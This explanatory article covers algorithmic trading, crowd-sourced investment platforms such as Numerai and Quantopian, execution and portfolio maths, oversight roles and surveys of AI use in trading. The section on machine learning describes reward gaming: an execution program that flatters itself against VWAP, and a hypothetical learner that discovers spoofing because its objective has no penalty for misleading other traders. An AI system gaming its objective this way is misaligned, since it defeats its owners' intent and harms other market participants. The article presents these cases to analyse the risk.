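# Algorithmic trading, crowd-sourced investment platforms and portfolio risk platforms: how they act on financial markets, how they fail, and what the people overseeing them need

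## What are these systems, and who is supposed to watch them?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least some features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human action. Crowd-sourced investment platforms collect strategies or forecasts from outside contributors and trade on them, or let customers copy them. Risk platforms gather a portfolio's positions and estimate how much they could lose, so that people can act on the estimate. Professional firms use all three, and retail customers increasingly have access to the first two. A failure in one of these systems can lose a lot of money before anyone works out what is happening, so firms, exchanges and governments employ people to watch them.

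The share of trading done by algorithms depends on the market and on how it is measured. ASIC (2025), Australia's markets regulator, estimated in August 2025 that algorithms did about 85% of the trading in the country's listed shares. For futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today, the estimate was 94% for contracts on the SPI 200 share index but only 46% for those on three-year Treasury bonds. The FSA (2025), Japan's financial regulator, counts only firms on its register of high-speed traders. The 55 firms registered at the end of June 2025 accounted for 32% of that month's trading value in shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. India's National Stock Exchange measures the share of turnover from servers that trading firms keep inside the exchange's own data centre. It reached a record 43.4% of share trading in the financial year that began in April 2026,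 according to TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). These figures are compatible because many algorithms are neither fast nor housed at an exchange. The EU markets regulator's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) gives no percentage but calls professional trading without algorithms "an exception nowadays".

### From an investor's order to a trade

Suppose a customer uses a phone app to buy 25 shares of a company. FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025), a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, follows an order of this size. It goes first to the customer's broker, whose software checks it against the law and the firm's own policies. The broker then fills the order itself or sends it to one of three places: an exchange, an alternative trading system (a venue that matches buyers and sellers without being an exchange),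 or a wholesaler (a dealer that often trades from its own stock of shares). The customer then gets a confirmation. Usually no person handles the order along the way, which is fairly new in some countries. In India, the portion of share turnover carried by systems that a broker's dealer operates fell from more than 60% in the 2015 financial year to about 25% in 2026, as the journalist Sachin Mampatta reported from exchange data.

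Even with 25 shares, the broker has to choose where to send the order. Some venues may offer a better price than the current quote but take longer, and in a fast market the delay can cost more than the better price is worth. US brokers have to weigh the chance of a better price against the risk of delay, according to *Executing an Order*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

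If the order goes to an exchange, the exchange compares it with the order book, its list of waiting buy and sell orders. Here is a small invented example.

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | 800 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 600 |
| Buy | $9.97 | 1,000 |
| Buy | $9.90 | 2,000 |

Orders at the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, here $10.00. The lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, here $10.02. The two-cent gap between them is the spread. A customer who sends a market order, meaning "buy now at the best available price", gets the 25 shares at $10.02 and pays $250.50. Selling them straight back at the bid would lose 50 cents, which goes to the dealers who offer to both buy and sell. A customer who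 won't pay more than $10.01 can send a limit order at that price instead. It would wait in the book as the new best bid, and it might never trade.

Now a fund sends a market order to sell 3,000 shares. The first 400 sell at $10.00, the next 600 at $9.99, then 1,000 at $9.97 and the last 1,000 at $9.90. The fund receives $29,864, an average of just over $9.95 a share and $136 less than if every share had sold at $10.00. The bid has fallen 1% to $9.90 and the spread has widened from two cents to twelve, without any news about the company.

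Liquidity means how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far. This book was liquid enough for someone selling 300 shares, but not 3,000. One sale can also set off another. Many investors leave stop orders with their brokers, and the SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin updated in August 2026, warns that a stop order becomes a market order once the price touches a chosen level and can then fill at a much worse price. Here, the fund's sale would trigger a stop order to sell 1,500 shares with a stop price of $9.95. The buyers left at $9.90 would take only 1,000 of those shares, and the other 500 would go to lower bidders, if there were any.

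Some trades do not go through an order book like this one. ESMA (2026) put on-book trading at about 75–80% of European share volume between 2022 and 2025.

### What to hold, and how to trade it

The fund decided to sell 3,000 shares and to sell them all at once. The first decision is about what to hold, and the second is about execution. Large firms often assign the two to different people and programs.

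An execution algorithm would have treated the 3,000 shares as a "parent" order and split it into "child" orders, say ten of 300 shares, sent one every six minutes. Each child order fits within the 400 shares wanted at $10.00, provided that new buyers refill the book between orders. Some algorithms send equal slices at regular intervals, another common method sizes the slices in proportion to the market's trading volume, and an "iceberg" order shows the market only a small part of its true size. Selling slowly carries a risk, since the price may fall for unrelated reasons during the hour. Hedge funds seem to find the trade-off worthwhile. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* reports that about 63% of those in a 2025 survey used algorithms for more than half of the value they traded, though the figure comes from a trade magazine's survey of its own respondents.

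A bad choice of holdings usually loses money only as fast as prices move, but a fault in execution can send thousands of unwanted orders within minutes. Each order may look harmless by itself, so ESMA expects firms to check the size of the parent order and the running total of its child orders, as well as each child order.

### Three kinds of system

EU law defines algorithmic trading quite broadly. It covers any trading in which a program sets a feature of an order other than the venue (whether to send it, when, at what price, how many shares, what to do with it afterwards). ESMA interprets this to include cases where a trader has to approve each order, because the program has still chosen the numbers. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as the trader then places the order without an algorithm's help. People make most of their remaining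 decisions beforehand: which markets the algorithm may trade in, how large its positions may grow, and when somebody should turn it off.

Crowd-sourced platforms get their investment ideas from outsiders. One type collects forecasts or strategies from many contributors, scores them, and combines the best into a portfolio. Contributors decide what to submit, and the operator decides how to score and weight the submissions and how much money to put behind them. Ordinary execution algorithms then do the buying and selling. The other type lets a retail customer choose which trader to copy and with how much money. Software then repeats that trader's orders in the customer's account, normally without asking again.

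A basic risk platform collects positions from every desk or fund, values them at current prices, and estimates the loss under various conditions. It doesn't trade. A person reads the results and decides whether to sell, hedge (take a second position that gains when the first one loses) or do nothing. If a firm connects the platform to its trading system so that positions shrink automatically when estimated losses pass a limit, without a person deciding on each order, ESMA counts the arrangement as algorithmic trading, even though the risk calculation is the same.

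Any of these systems can also run on different kinds of logic. With a fixed rule, a developer writes down what the system should do, such as "sell if the price drops 5% below its 50-day average", and anyone who can read the code can predict what it will do. With statistical learning, the developer chooses the past data and the goal, and a fitting procedure finds the numerical weights that best meet that goal on the data. The weights can be inspected, but in a large model they rarely explain why it produced a particular output. A large language model (LLM) is also a statistical model, trained on text to produce more text. In a trading agent, the LLM reads news, company reports and prices and writes out which trade to make. It can use information that no rule anticipated, but it can also give different answers to the same question.

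Whoever approves the system can check a rule by reading it, but has to judge a learned model largely by its behaviour, which changes with retraining. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody tested.

### Positions and what they can lose

A trader with $10,000 borrows $40,000 and buys 5,000 shares at $10.00. The trader's exposure, the amount of money at risk if prices move, is $50,000. Leverage is exposure divided by the trader's own money, which here is five. The fund's clumsy sale lowered the bid by 1%, to $9.90, so the trader has lost $500, which is 1% of the exposure but 5% of the trader's own money. If the price fell 20%, the trader would lose the full $10,000.

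Volatility measures how widely returns swing around their average, usually as a standard deviation scaled to a year. Drawdown is the fall from a previous high. An account that peaked at $12,000 and now holds $9,000 has a drawdown of 25%.

A backtest runs a strategy on past data to see how it would have done. Recorded prices do not react to the strategy's own orders, so a simple backtest would credit the fund in the order book example with selling 3,000 shares at $10.00. Firms also have to choose which periods to test on. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Some picked periods of market stress and added new ones as they happened, while testing at others lacked sophistication or seemed to cover only a narrow range of conditions.

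### Who is watching

Several people and organisations can interrupt a trade that is going wrong, and each sees a different part of it. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches the market. It can be a hard block, which rejects the order, or a soft block, which shows a warning that the user can override.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
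| Trader | Their own strategies, orders and positions, as they change | Their own algorithm; a soft block is theirs to override, a hard block is not |
| Developer | The code, the tests and the error logs | A faulty version, by withholding or withdrawing it |
| Risk manager | Positions and losses across the firm | Orders above a limit, through hard blocks; a desk that has lost too much |
| Compliance officer | Alerts about possible market abuse; approval records | A launch, where the firm requires their consent |
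| Broker | Orders that customers send through it, but not their dealings elsewhere | Those orders, or the customer's access |
| Venue | Every firm's orders, in its own market only | Trading in a security, with a circuit breaker (a pause when prices move too far) |
| Public supervisor | Records from many firms, mostly after the event | A firm's automated trading, where the law allows |

Firms usually separate the traders who take risk, and the developers who build for them, from the risk managers and compliance officers who set limits and question what the traders do. Ideally, the pay and promotion of risk and compliance staff do not depend on the trading desk. Internal auditors then examine whether the limits and questioning work. ESMA's expectations follow this pattern. Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the pre-trade controls together, with technical help from IT, and a trader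 who wants a hard block changed has to involve risk and compliance. The risk function leads a yearly self-assessment, internal audit reviews it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it.

Oversight is patchier in practice. All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's own servers. But in some cases no document made clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance officers had only a weak grasp of how they worked. Some firms that bought algorithms from outside did not properly understand how the supplier had developed them. Checkers without that understanding can approve an algorithm but can't really challenge it. The better firms kept an inventory that listed each algorithm's intended behaviour, owner, permitted users and markets, and sometimes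 its risk limits. When several algorithms are running at once, the inventory helps staff work out which one to turn off.

Retail customers have much less oversight. Someone who runs a trading program at home, or copies a stranger's trades through an app, is both trader and risk manager, with no compliance officer or auditor. The outside checks come from the broker or platform, the trading venue and the financial supervisor.

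Supervisors' powers have not always kept up with the markets either. In Australian share markets, ASIC can order a firm to limit or stop its automated trading at once. In futures markets, as of August 2025, ASIC had only limited powers to give directions, and these covered connections to exchange "terminals", which had not existed since 2017. ASIC was by then proposing to align the futures rules with those for shares.

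## How does a trading algorithm turn market data into orders?

A fund has $10 million and is considering shares in the company from the order book example, where buyers bid $10.00 and sellers ask $10.02. Its program works in stages. It reads and cleans market data, reduces the data to a few numbers and makes a forecast. It uses the forecast to work out what position to hold, then when and where to trade, and finally it records what it bought. A wrong number that looks plausible is worse than a crash, because somebody notices a crash, whereas the later stages carry on normally with the wrong number.

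### From raw data to a forecast

An exchange's data feed is a stream of short messages, each reporting that someone added an order, someone cancelled one, or two orders traded. The program rebuilds the order book from these messages, so a single lost message leaves its copy wrong from then on. If it misses the cancellation of the 300 shares on offer at $10.02, it goes on counting shares that nobody is selling. Exchanges usually number their messages, which lets the receiver spot a gap. A feed that stops is harder to spot, because the last price stays in memory and looks the same as it would in a quiet market. The program can reject prices older than a set age, but the limit has to suit the asset, since a few seconds is old for a large company's shares, while some bonds go days without a trade.

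Cleaning means putting the data into consistent units and removing errors. The London exchange quotes many shares in pence, so a program that reads prices as pounds would record a £10 share as £1,000. Errors that large are easy to catch, but smaller ones can be harder to spot. When a company pays a 1% dividend, its share price normally drops by about 1% once new buyers no longer qualify for the payment. Unless someone adjusts the price history, this looks like an ordinary fall in price. A filter that discards any move above 10% won't catch it, and will also discard the real prices in a crash. Format changes can also introduce errors. If a data supplier switches from reporting trading volume in lots of 100 shares to single shares, and the program still multiplies by 100, it overstates market volume a hundredfold, and any order limit that depends on volume becomes a hundred times too loose.

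Features are the numbers that go into the forecast, such as the return over the past week or the balance of the order book. With 400 shares waiting at the best bid and 300 at the best ask, the balance is (400 − 300) ÷ 700, or about 0.14, which many short-term traders treat as a hint that the price will rise. A feature that counts news stories will be zero on a quiet day, but also when the news feed is broken. Another common problem is testing a decision with information that wasn't available at the time, such as the day's closing price for a trade made at 3 p.m. The backtest results then look much better than the live ones.

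Firms increasingly feed text and other unusual data into their trading algorithms. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, lists social media posts, satellite images and transcripts of earnings calls. It warns that someone could steer a trading model by planting false data in such sources, without directly manipulating the share price. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, gives an illustrative example of a currency dealer that uses LLMs to turn news and analyst reports into signals. Because LLMs are slow, the dealer keeps them several steps away from any client or trading venue.

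The simplest kind of forecast multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that best fitted past data. Suppose the fund forecasts that the price will rise 0.7% over the next five trading days. That rise is small compared with the share's random price movements. If the share's volatility is 2% a day, its five-day volatility is 2% × √5, or about 4.5%, so even a perfectly good forecast of this size gets the direction right only about 56% of the time (assuming bell-shaped returns).

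It also takes a long time to notice when a forecast like this has stopped working. The fund would need about 163 separate five-day periods, or more than three years, for its average gain to stand two standard errors above zero. Forecasting many companies at once shortens the wait, but by less than the number of companies suggests if their prices move together. A program that forecasts the next few seconds makes thousands of predictions a day, so its owner can quickly tell whether it works. FMSB points out that a firm can always compare a forecast with what happened, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at it. For slow forecasts, though, the conditions that the model was fitted on may have ended long before the firm has enough results to judge it. AFM adds that periods of market stress are hard to model because they differ from the historical data that firms use for training.

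### How much to hold

A forecast alone does not determine how much to buy. The standard rule goes back to Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952), and it trades expected return against risk. If *w* is the list of portfolio shares to put in each asset, *μ* the list of expected returns, *Σ* the table of variances and covariances (how much each return varies, and how far each pair moves together) and *γ* the investor's risk aversion, the rule picks the *w* that makes this as large as possible:

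*w*ᵀ*μ* − (*γ*/2) *w*ᵀ*Σw*

The first part is the portfolio's expected return, and the second is a penalty that grows with the portfolio's variance. With no other limits, the optimal portfolio is *w* = (1/*γ*) *Σ*⁻¹*μ*. For one risky asset, this is the expected return divided by the product of risk aversion and variance.

Before using the formula, the fund has to take off its trading costs. Buying at $10.02 and later selling at $10.00 costs 0.2%. The fund's own buying and selling will also push the price against it, and the program estimates that this costs another 0.1% over the round trip. (The cost really depends on the size of the order, which the program hasn't chosen yet, so it either starts from a guess or solves for both together.) That leaves 0.4% of the 0.7%. The five-day variance is 4.47% squared, or 0.002, and the fund has set its risk aversion at 20:

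0.004 ÷ (20 × 0.002) = 0.10

So the target is 10% of the portfolio, which is $1 million or about 100,000 shares. Without the trading costs, the target would have been 17.5%. If the forecast had been a rise of only 0.25%, less than the 0.3% that the trade costs, the best decision would have been to buy nothing.

It is easy to mix up the time units here without noticing, because the calculation still produces a number. If someone pairs the five-day return with the one-day variance of 0.0004, the same formula gives a target of 50% of the portfolio.

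Covariances matter once there are several assets. Ignoring costs, suppose two companies each have a forecast of 0.4%, the same variance as before, and a correlation of 0.8. The rule puts 5.6% in each, compared with 10% in each if they moved independently, because holding both is nearly the same bet twice. If the second forecast falls to 0.3%, the first position doubles to 11.1% and the second becomes −1.4%, meaning that the fund should sell borrowed shares in a company that it expects to rise. The formula is correctly using the second company to hedge the first, but a change of 0.1 percentage points, too small for anyone to forecast reliably, has reversed the second position. Many firms therefore cap individual positions or pull their estimates towards an average, although this means following the formula less closely.

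### How fast to trade

The fund now wants 100,000 shares, and the whole sell side of the example book holds 1,600. In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (2000), Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss set out the usual way to weigh the market impact of trading fast (how far the order pushes the price) against the price risk of trading slowly. They choose the schedule that minimises

expected cost + *λ* × variance of the cost

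where *λ* is how much the trader cares about risk. They split market impact in two. Temporary impact lasts only for the trade itself and grows with trading speed. Permanent impact stays in the price, and in their basic model it costs essentially the same however the trader spreads the order, so the schedule depends on the temporary part.

Suppose the market trades 3,000 of these shares a minute and the fund limits itself to 10% of that. It can send one child order of 300 shares a minute, the same number as are on offer at $10.02, and finish in 334 minutes, or about five and a half hours. If the temporary impact at this speed is half a cent a share, it totals $500. The share price typically moves 20 cents in a 390-minute trading day, so the standard deviation of the total cost is about $10,700. Trading twice as fast doubles the impact to $1,000 and cuts the standard deviation to about $7,600.

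The forecast rise of 0.7% over five days, or 1.4 cents a day, is another reason to trade quickly. On average, the slow schedule misses about $600 of that gain and the fast one about $300. Including these missed gains, the slow schedule costs $1,100 and the fast one $1,300, so the reduction in risk looks fairly cheap at $200.

Almgren and Chriss also found the best shape for the schedule. If *X* is the whole order and *T* the time allowed, the number of shares still to trade at time *t* is *X* sinh(*κ*(*T* − *t*)) ÷ sinh(*κT*), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This number falls fast at first and then flattens out. *κ* rises with volatility and with *λ*, and falls as the cost of market impact rises. A trader who doesn't care about risk has *κ* = 0 and trades in equal slices. Here is the fund's order with *κT* = 2 for comparison.

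| Part of the schedule | Equal slices | Front-loaded (*κT* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 25,000 | 41,300 |
| Second quarter | 25,000 | 26,300 |
| Third quarter | 25,000 | 18,000 |
| Last quarter | 25,000 | 14,400 |

The front-loaded version would have to trade about 495 shares a minute in the first quarter, which is more than 16% of the market's volume. The fund's limit is 10%, so it can't use this version unless someone raises the limit.

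All of this depends on an estimate of market impact, which nobody can observe directly because the fund never finds out what the price would have done without its order. A 2023 ESMA paper, covered in The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*, called impact "notoriously hard to model", especially for less liquid securities. The volume forecast can also be wrong. If the market trades at half its usual pace all day, the fund has bought only 58,500 shares by the close and has to decide whether to continue the next day with a forecast that is a day older.

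### Sending orders and counting what came back

A smart order router sends each child order to the venue with the best combination of price, fees and chance of a trade. It estimates that chance from earlier orders, so if a venue gave poor results last year, the router stops using it and gets no new data that could show an improvement. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading excludes a router that only picks the venue, but presumably includes one that also decides how to split an order, because it is choosing sizes.

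Each order passes through the firm's pre-trade controls just before it leaves. The venue then reports each fill, or completed purchase or sale, and the program updates its record of the position. If the report of a 300-share fill gets lost, the program still treats those shares as not yet bought and may buy them again. If the program resends any order that gets no reply within a second, a slow connection can turn one order into several. Firms guard against these errors by giving each order a unique number and comparing their own records with the broker's, but an end-of-day comparison finds the mistake hours after it happened.

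The fund's own trades also change the data used for the next forecast. Its buying pushes the price up slightly, and the rise appears in the next minute's data. If "recent return" is one of the features, the forecast rises too, and the program buys more. FMSB gives a hypothetical corporate bond example in which a program treats a price move as a signal when its own trades are causing it. Removing the fund's effect from the data would need a good model of market impact, which, as already noted, is hard to build.

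A missed fill can do faster damage at a market maker, meaning a dealer that earns the spread. It doesn't want a large position in either direction. Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov, in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (2008), worked out where such a dealer should centre its quotes:

centre = mid-price − inventory × risk aversion × variance of the price × time left

The mid-price is halfway between the market's bid and ask, here $10.01. Suppose the last three terms multiply to half a cent for every 1,000 shares. With no inventory and a two-cent spread, the dealer quotes $10.00 and $10.02. After it buys 2,000 shares, the centre drops by one cent and the quotes become $9.99 and $10.01. Other dealers still bid $10.00, so sellers go to them, while buyers come to this dealer for the cheapest offer, and its inventory tends to shrink. If the dealer is short, having sold more shares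 than it owned, the quotes move up in the same way. In the full model, the width of the spread also depends on risk and on how quickly customers disappear as quotes get worse.

If the program misses the reports of 4,000 shares sold, its records will show 2,000 shares in hand when the dealer is really 2,000 short. The formula still works as intended, but it uses the wrong position, so the program keeps its prices low to sell shares the dealer doesn't have, and every sale increases the short position.

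### Machine learning, and getting what you asked for

Machine learning can replace the hand-built part of almost any stage. Supervised learning fits a model to past examples with known answers, such as a set of features and the return that followed. It suits forecasts of price, volume and the chance that an order will be filled. According to FMSB, such models usually sit in small modules of a larger system that otherwise runs on ordinary code.

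Execution has no list of right answers to learn from, because nobody knows what the best order at 11:04 would have been. Firms can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward for each and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. For the fund's order, the inputs at each step might be the shares left to buy, the time left, the spread and the balance of the book. The action is how many shares to buy and at what price, and the reward is the saving compared with the starting price. The program can adapt to conditions that a fixed schedule ignores, for example by waiting when the spread is wide. FMSB's hypothetical currency dealer uses reinforcement learning both to time orders and to adjust the prices it quotes to clients.

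Most of the training has to happen in a simulator, since trial and error with real money is expensive. The simulator must therefore include assumptions about how other traders respond. If its simulated sellers return too quickly after each purchase, the program will trade too fast in the real market, and the problem won't show up in tests run in the same simulator.

Even with a good simulator, the owner may have given the program the wrong goal. A common benchmark for execution is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total money that changed hands divided by the number of shares traded. A program that trades heavily can score well against VWAP despite overpaying, because its own trades count toward the average. Suppose it buys so aggressively that it accounts for 90% of the day's volume, at an average of $10.30, while everyone else trades at $10.00. VWAP is then $10.27,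 so the program did only three cents worse than the benchmark, although it paid 29 cents more than the mid-price it started from. Rewarding savings against the starting price fixes this, but if the reward counts only the shares the program buys, then in a rising market it earns the highest reward by buying nothing. The owner has to add a penalty for unfinished orders and decide how large it should be.

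Leaving something out of a program's objective can lead to illegal trading. FMSB describes a hypothetical program that aims for the best possible execution and learns that its real orders fill more easily when it places large orders on the other side of the book and quickly cancels them. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the tactic increases the program's reward and the objective has no penalty for misleading other traders. AFM similarly wants firms to stop models from exploiting loopholes in their objectives or constraints.

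FMSB argues that the risk comes more from the scope and complexity of the task than from the technique. That seems mostly right, since a simple hand-written program that targets VWAP would have the same flaw. But hand-written code would contain a visible instruction to place and cancel orders, while a firm using reinforcement learning has to detect the behaviour from the orders themselves.

### How much AI is in trading now

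The best-known European figures suggest that firms use very little AI for algorithmic trading. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2025 that drew 728 responses from investment firms, fund managers, banks and others. Respondents described 836 uses of AI, about half of them already in production. Ten were for algorithmic trading and three for high-frequency trading, together 1.6% of the total. Another 19 were for choosing portfolios and 20 for managing portfolio risk. Most of the rest were office work such as drafting, summarising, translating and writing code. Respondents classed 5% of the uses as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop.

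The French part of the exercise had similar results. In AMF's *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026), 90% of 69 financial firms already used AI or planned to within a year. But just 1% of the 106 uses they described in detail applied directly to investment services.

Other evidence, however, suggests that AI use is widespread. Bagattini (2024), a paper by ESMA staff, cited a 2023 AFM study which found that Dutch trading firms used machine learning in 80–100% of their trading algorithms. In April 2026, AFM still called the practice widespread. In the same month as its survey report, ESMA itself referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading.

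The two pictures are probably compatible. Several of Europe's largest specialist trading firms are Dutch, but the survey included only eight firms from the Netherlands, against 184 from Portugal and 135 from Malta. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer. The survey was also voluntary and asked each firm for at most three main uses, as Chmiel (2026) points out in *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. A bank that listed a chatbot, a translation tool and a coding assistant would have had no room to report AI used in trading, while a trading firm's forecasting model would count as one use even if it influenced millions of orders. Some firms may also have left out ordinary machine learning because, according to FMSB, some people in the industry don't regard it as AI. The survey is decent evidence of how many firms use AI for trading but almost none of how much trading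 involves AI, which no official survey yet seems to measure.

British figures have a similar gap. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that about 75% of the financial firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had adopted AI, but that figure counts any use of AI for any purpose. Only 118 firms took part, and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) shows that 50 of them were UK banks. A new round of the survey was open until the end of July 2026, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

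The Dutch figures cover machine learning in general rather than LLMs in particular. EU fund managers use LLMs mainly to support human decisions, according to MLex's *EU fund managers use AI mainly to support human-driven investments, ESMA says*. FMSB wrote in February 2026 that, as far as its members knew, no one was using generative AI to trade directly. In a speech by the end of September, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said that most uses still involved limited autonomy, but that AI agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). ESMA had collected its answers from fund managers a year before Lagarde's speech.

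## How do crowd-sourced investment platforms choose strategies, and why do good test results mislead them?

A crowd-sourced platform gets its forecasting models from strangers and often never sees the code, so it has to judge the models mostly by their results. Those results look too good whenever someone has picked them out of many attempts. A trading firm's risk manager can ask the colleague who built a model how many versions came before it, but the strangers who submit models to a platform may not have counted.

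### Platforms that collect code

Quantopian, a Boston company founded in 2011, gave anyone free market data and a website for writing and backtesting algorithms. Authors kept their code private, and the company said its employees could not normally read it, though they could review how each algorithm performed. Quantopian invested its investors' money using the algorithms it liked best and paid their authors a share of the proceeds. By August 2018 it had more than 210,000 members and had allocated as much as $50 million to a single algorithm.

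The strategies underperformed, and Quantopian announced in February 2020 that it would return investors' money. It closed the community platform that November. An obvious possible cause of the underperformance is overfitting, which means fitting a strategy to chance patterns in past data that do not recur. Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, since many professional funds with similar strategies also did badly in those years.

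Other platforms use variations on this design. Quantiacs runs contests and gives the winners 10% of the profits their algorithms make. QuantConnect opened a marketplace in 2017 where funds could license algorithms for a monthly fee. WorldQuant, which manages about $10 billion, pays outside consultants for "alphas", small pieces of code that each predict price movements. Its staff combine these alphas into portfolios. Its library held 4 million alphas in 2017.

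### How Numerai works

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund, asks outsiders for forecasts instead of code. It gives them a free dataset, which Numerai's *Data* describes as a table where each row is one company's shares on one date. Each row lists facts known on that date, such as analysts' ratings, along with a target to predict. The default target is the share's return over the next 60 business days, minus the part that broader market trends explain.

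For years Numerai disguised this data. It left out company names and changed the identifiers every week, so contributors couldn't follow a company over time or use their models outside the tournament. Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026), released on 16 October, has 1,040 features and real share identifiers. Because everyone works from the same table, Numerai can compare contributors fairly and check that no column contains information from the future. Real identifiers make that check for future information less useful, because a contributor, or an AI model trained on recent text, already knows which companies did well in 2020 and can build a model that looks excellent on 2020 data.

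According to Numerai's *Getting Started*, the platform publishes current data from Tuesday to Saturday, and contributors send back one number for each share as their forecast. They submit their forecasts before the outcomes are known, so they cannot fit them to the results.

The scores become final about 12 weeks later. One, NCORR, measures how closely the forecasts matched later returns. The other, NMMC, measures what Numerai calls the prediction's contribution to the Meta Model, the combined forecast that the fund trades on. Roughly, Numerai removes from the prediction whatever the Meta Model already contains and scores the rest. In *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, a Numerai forum thread about an earlier version of the score, a participant described this as correlating returns with the part of a prediction that is independent of the Meta Model. NMMC lets Numerai see whether a model adds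 anything or just repeats what others have sent.

Contributors can back a forecast with a stake in Numerai's own crypto token, NMR. Under the rules for rounds from 6 November 2026, set out in Numerai's *Staking*, the return on a stake is

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

with a maximum gain of 200% and a maximum loss of 100%. Suppose a contributor stakes 1 NMR. With an NCORR of 0.01 and an NMMC of 0.005, the gain is 0.24 NMR. If the NMMC is −0.003 instead, the contributor loses 0.016 NMR even though the forecast was right on average, because the part that differed from everyone else's was wrong. Numerai destroys the tokens that contributors lose, so it doesn't collect them as income.

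The unequal caps slightly favour erratic models. A model with no skill whose uncapped return is equally likely to be +150% or −150% would gain 150% or lose only 100%. Numerai also scheduled a cut in rewards, starting in mid-November, for models whose forecasts change a lot, presumably because following them means more trading. A model whose churn (how much its forecasts change) averages 0.2 on Numerai's scale keeps about 54% of its gain.

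The Meta Model weights each forecast by its stake. If three models stake 60, 30 and 10 NMR and rank a share at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined rank is 0.71. Forecasts without a stake get scores but no weight, so newcomers can build a record without affecting the fund. The fund then builds a portfolio from the combined ranks while removing its exposure to whole markets, countries and sectors. At this step, Numerai can check positions and apply limits without knowing anything about the contributors.

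A stake shows that someone believes in a forecast, but the forecast may still be bad. Numerai acknowledges that random submissions will sometimes score well. The scores also provide less evidence than the same number of independent scores would, because the 60-day periods they cover overlap. A year has about 250 rounds, but only about four of these periods fit into a year without sharing any days. Because forecasts are weighted by the money staked on them, a rich contributor can start with more influence than a skilled one.

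### Numerai's record

Numerai managed more than $900 million by December 2026, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. Numerai plans to close its main fund to new investors at $1 billion. Much of the growth probably came from new money, since J.P. Morgan's asset management arm had pledged in August 2025 to invest up to $500 million, according to crypto.news' *Numerai raises $30m to build the last hedge fund*.

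Numerai's returns have been uneven. The company first published its fund's performance in early 2022, claiming in the post's title that the fund had outperformed by 26%. Companies tend to start publishing when their results are good, so that record deserves some skepticism. According to press reports, the fund then gained about 20% in 2022, lost about 17% in 2023 and gained about 25% in 2024.

A single year's return, good or bad, is weak evidence of a fund's quality. The usual measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A fund with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, still does worse than the risk-free rate in about one year out of six.

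### The best of 1,000 useless strategies

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 strategies, each with a four-year backtest, and none has any skill. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but their measured ratios vary by chance. If annual returns have a volatility of *σ*, their average over *y* years has a standard error of *σ*/√*y*. Dividing by *σ* gives a standard error of about 1/√*y* for the Sharpe ratio, or 0.5 for four years.

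A measured Sharpe ratio of 1.6 is therefore 3.2 standard errors above zero. If returns are normally distributed, a given useless strategy has about a 0.069% chance of reaching 1.6. The chance that all 1,000 independent strategies stay below 1.6 is 0.99931¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%, so the best one also has about a 50% chance of beating it.

The expected value of the best result is slightly higher, at 1.62. A standard approximation for *N* independent strategies is

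expected best ≈ (1/√*y*) × [(1 − *γ*) *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* *z*(1 − 1/(*eN*))]

Here *z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*, *γ* is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. With *N* = 1,000, the bracket is 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.26, and half of that is 1.63, a figure that falls only slowly as more data is added.

| Useless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 4 years | 10 years |
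|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

WorldQuant's library holds 4 million strategies. If they were all independent, the four-year figure would be about 2.6. But many of them must resemble one another, and similar strategies count as fewer trials. For example, a rule that uses a 50-day average is almost the same bet as one that uses a 51-day average.

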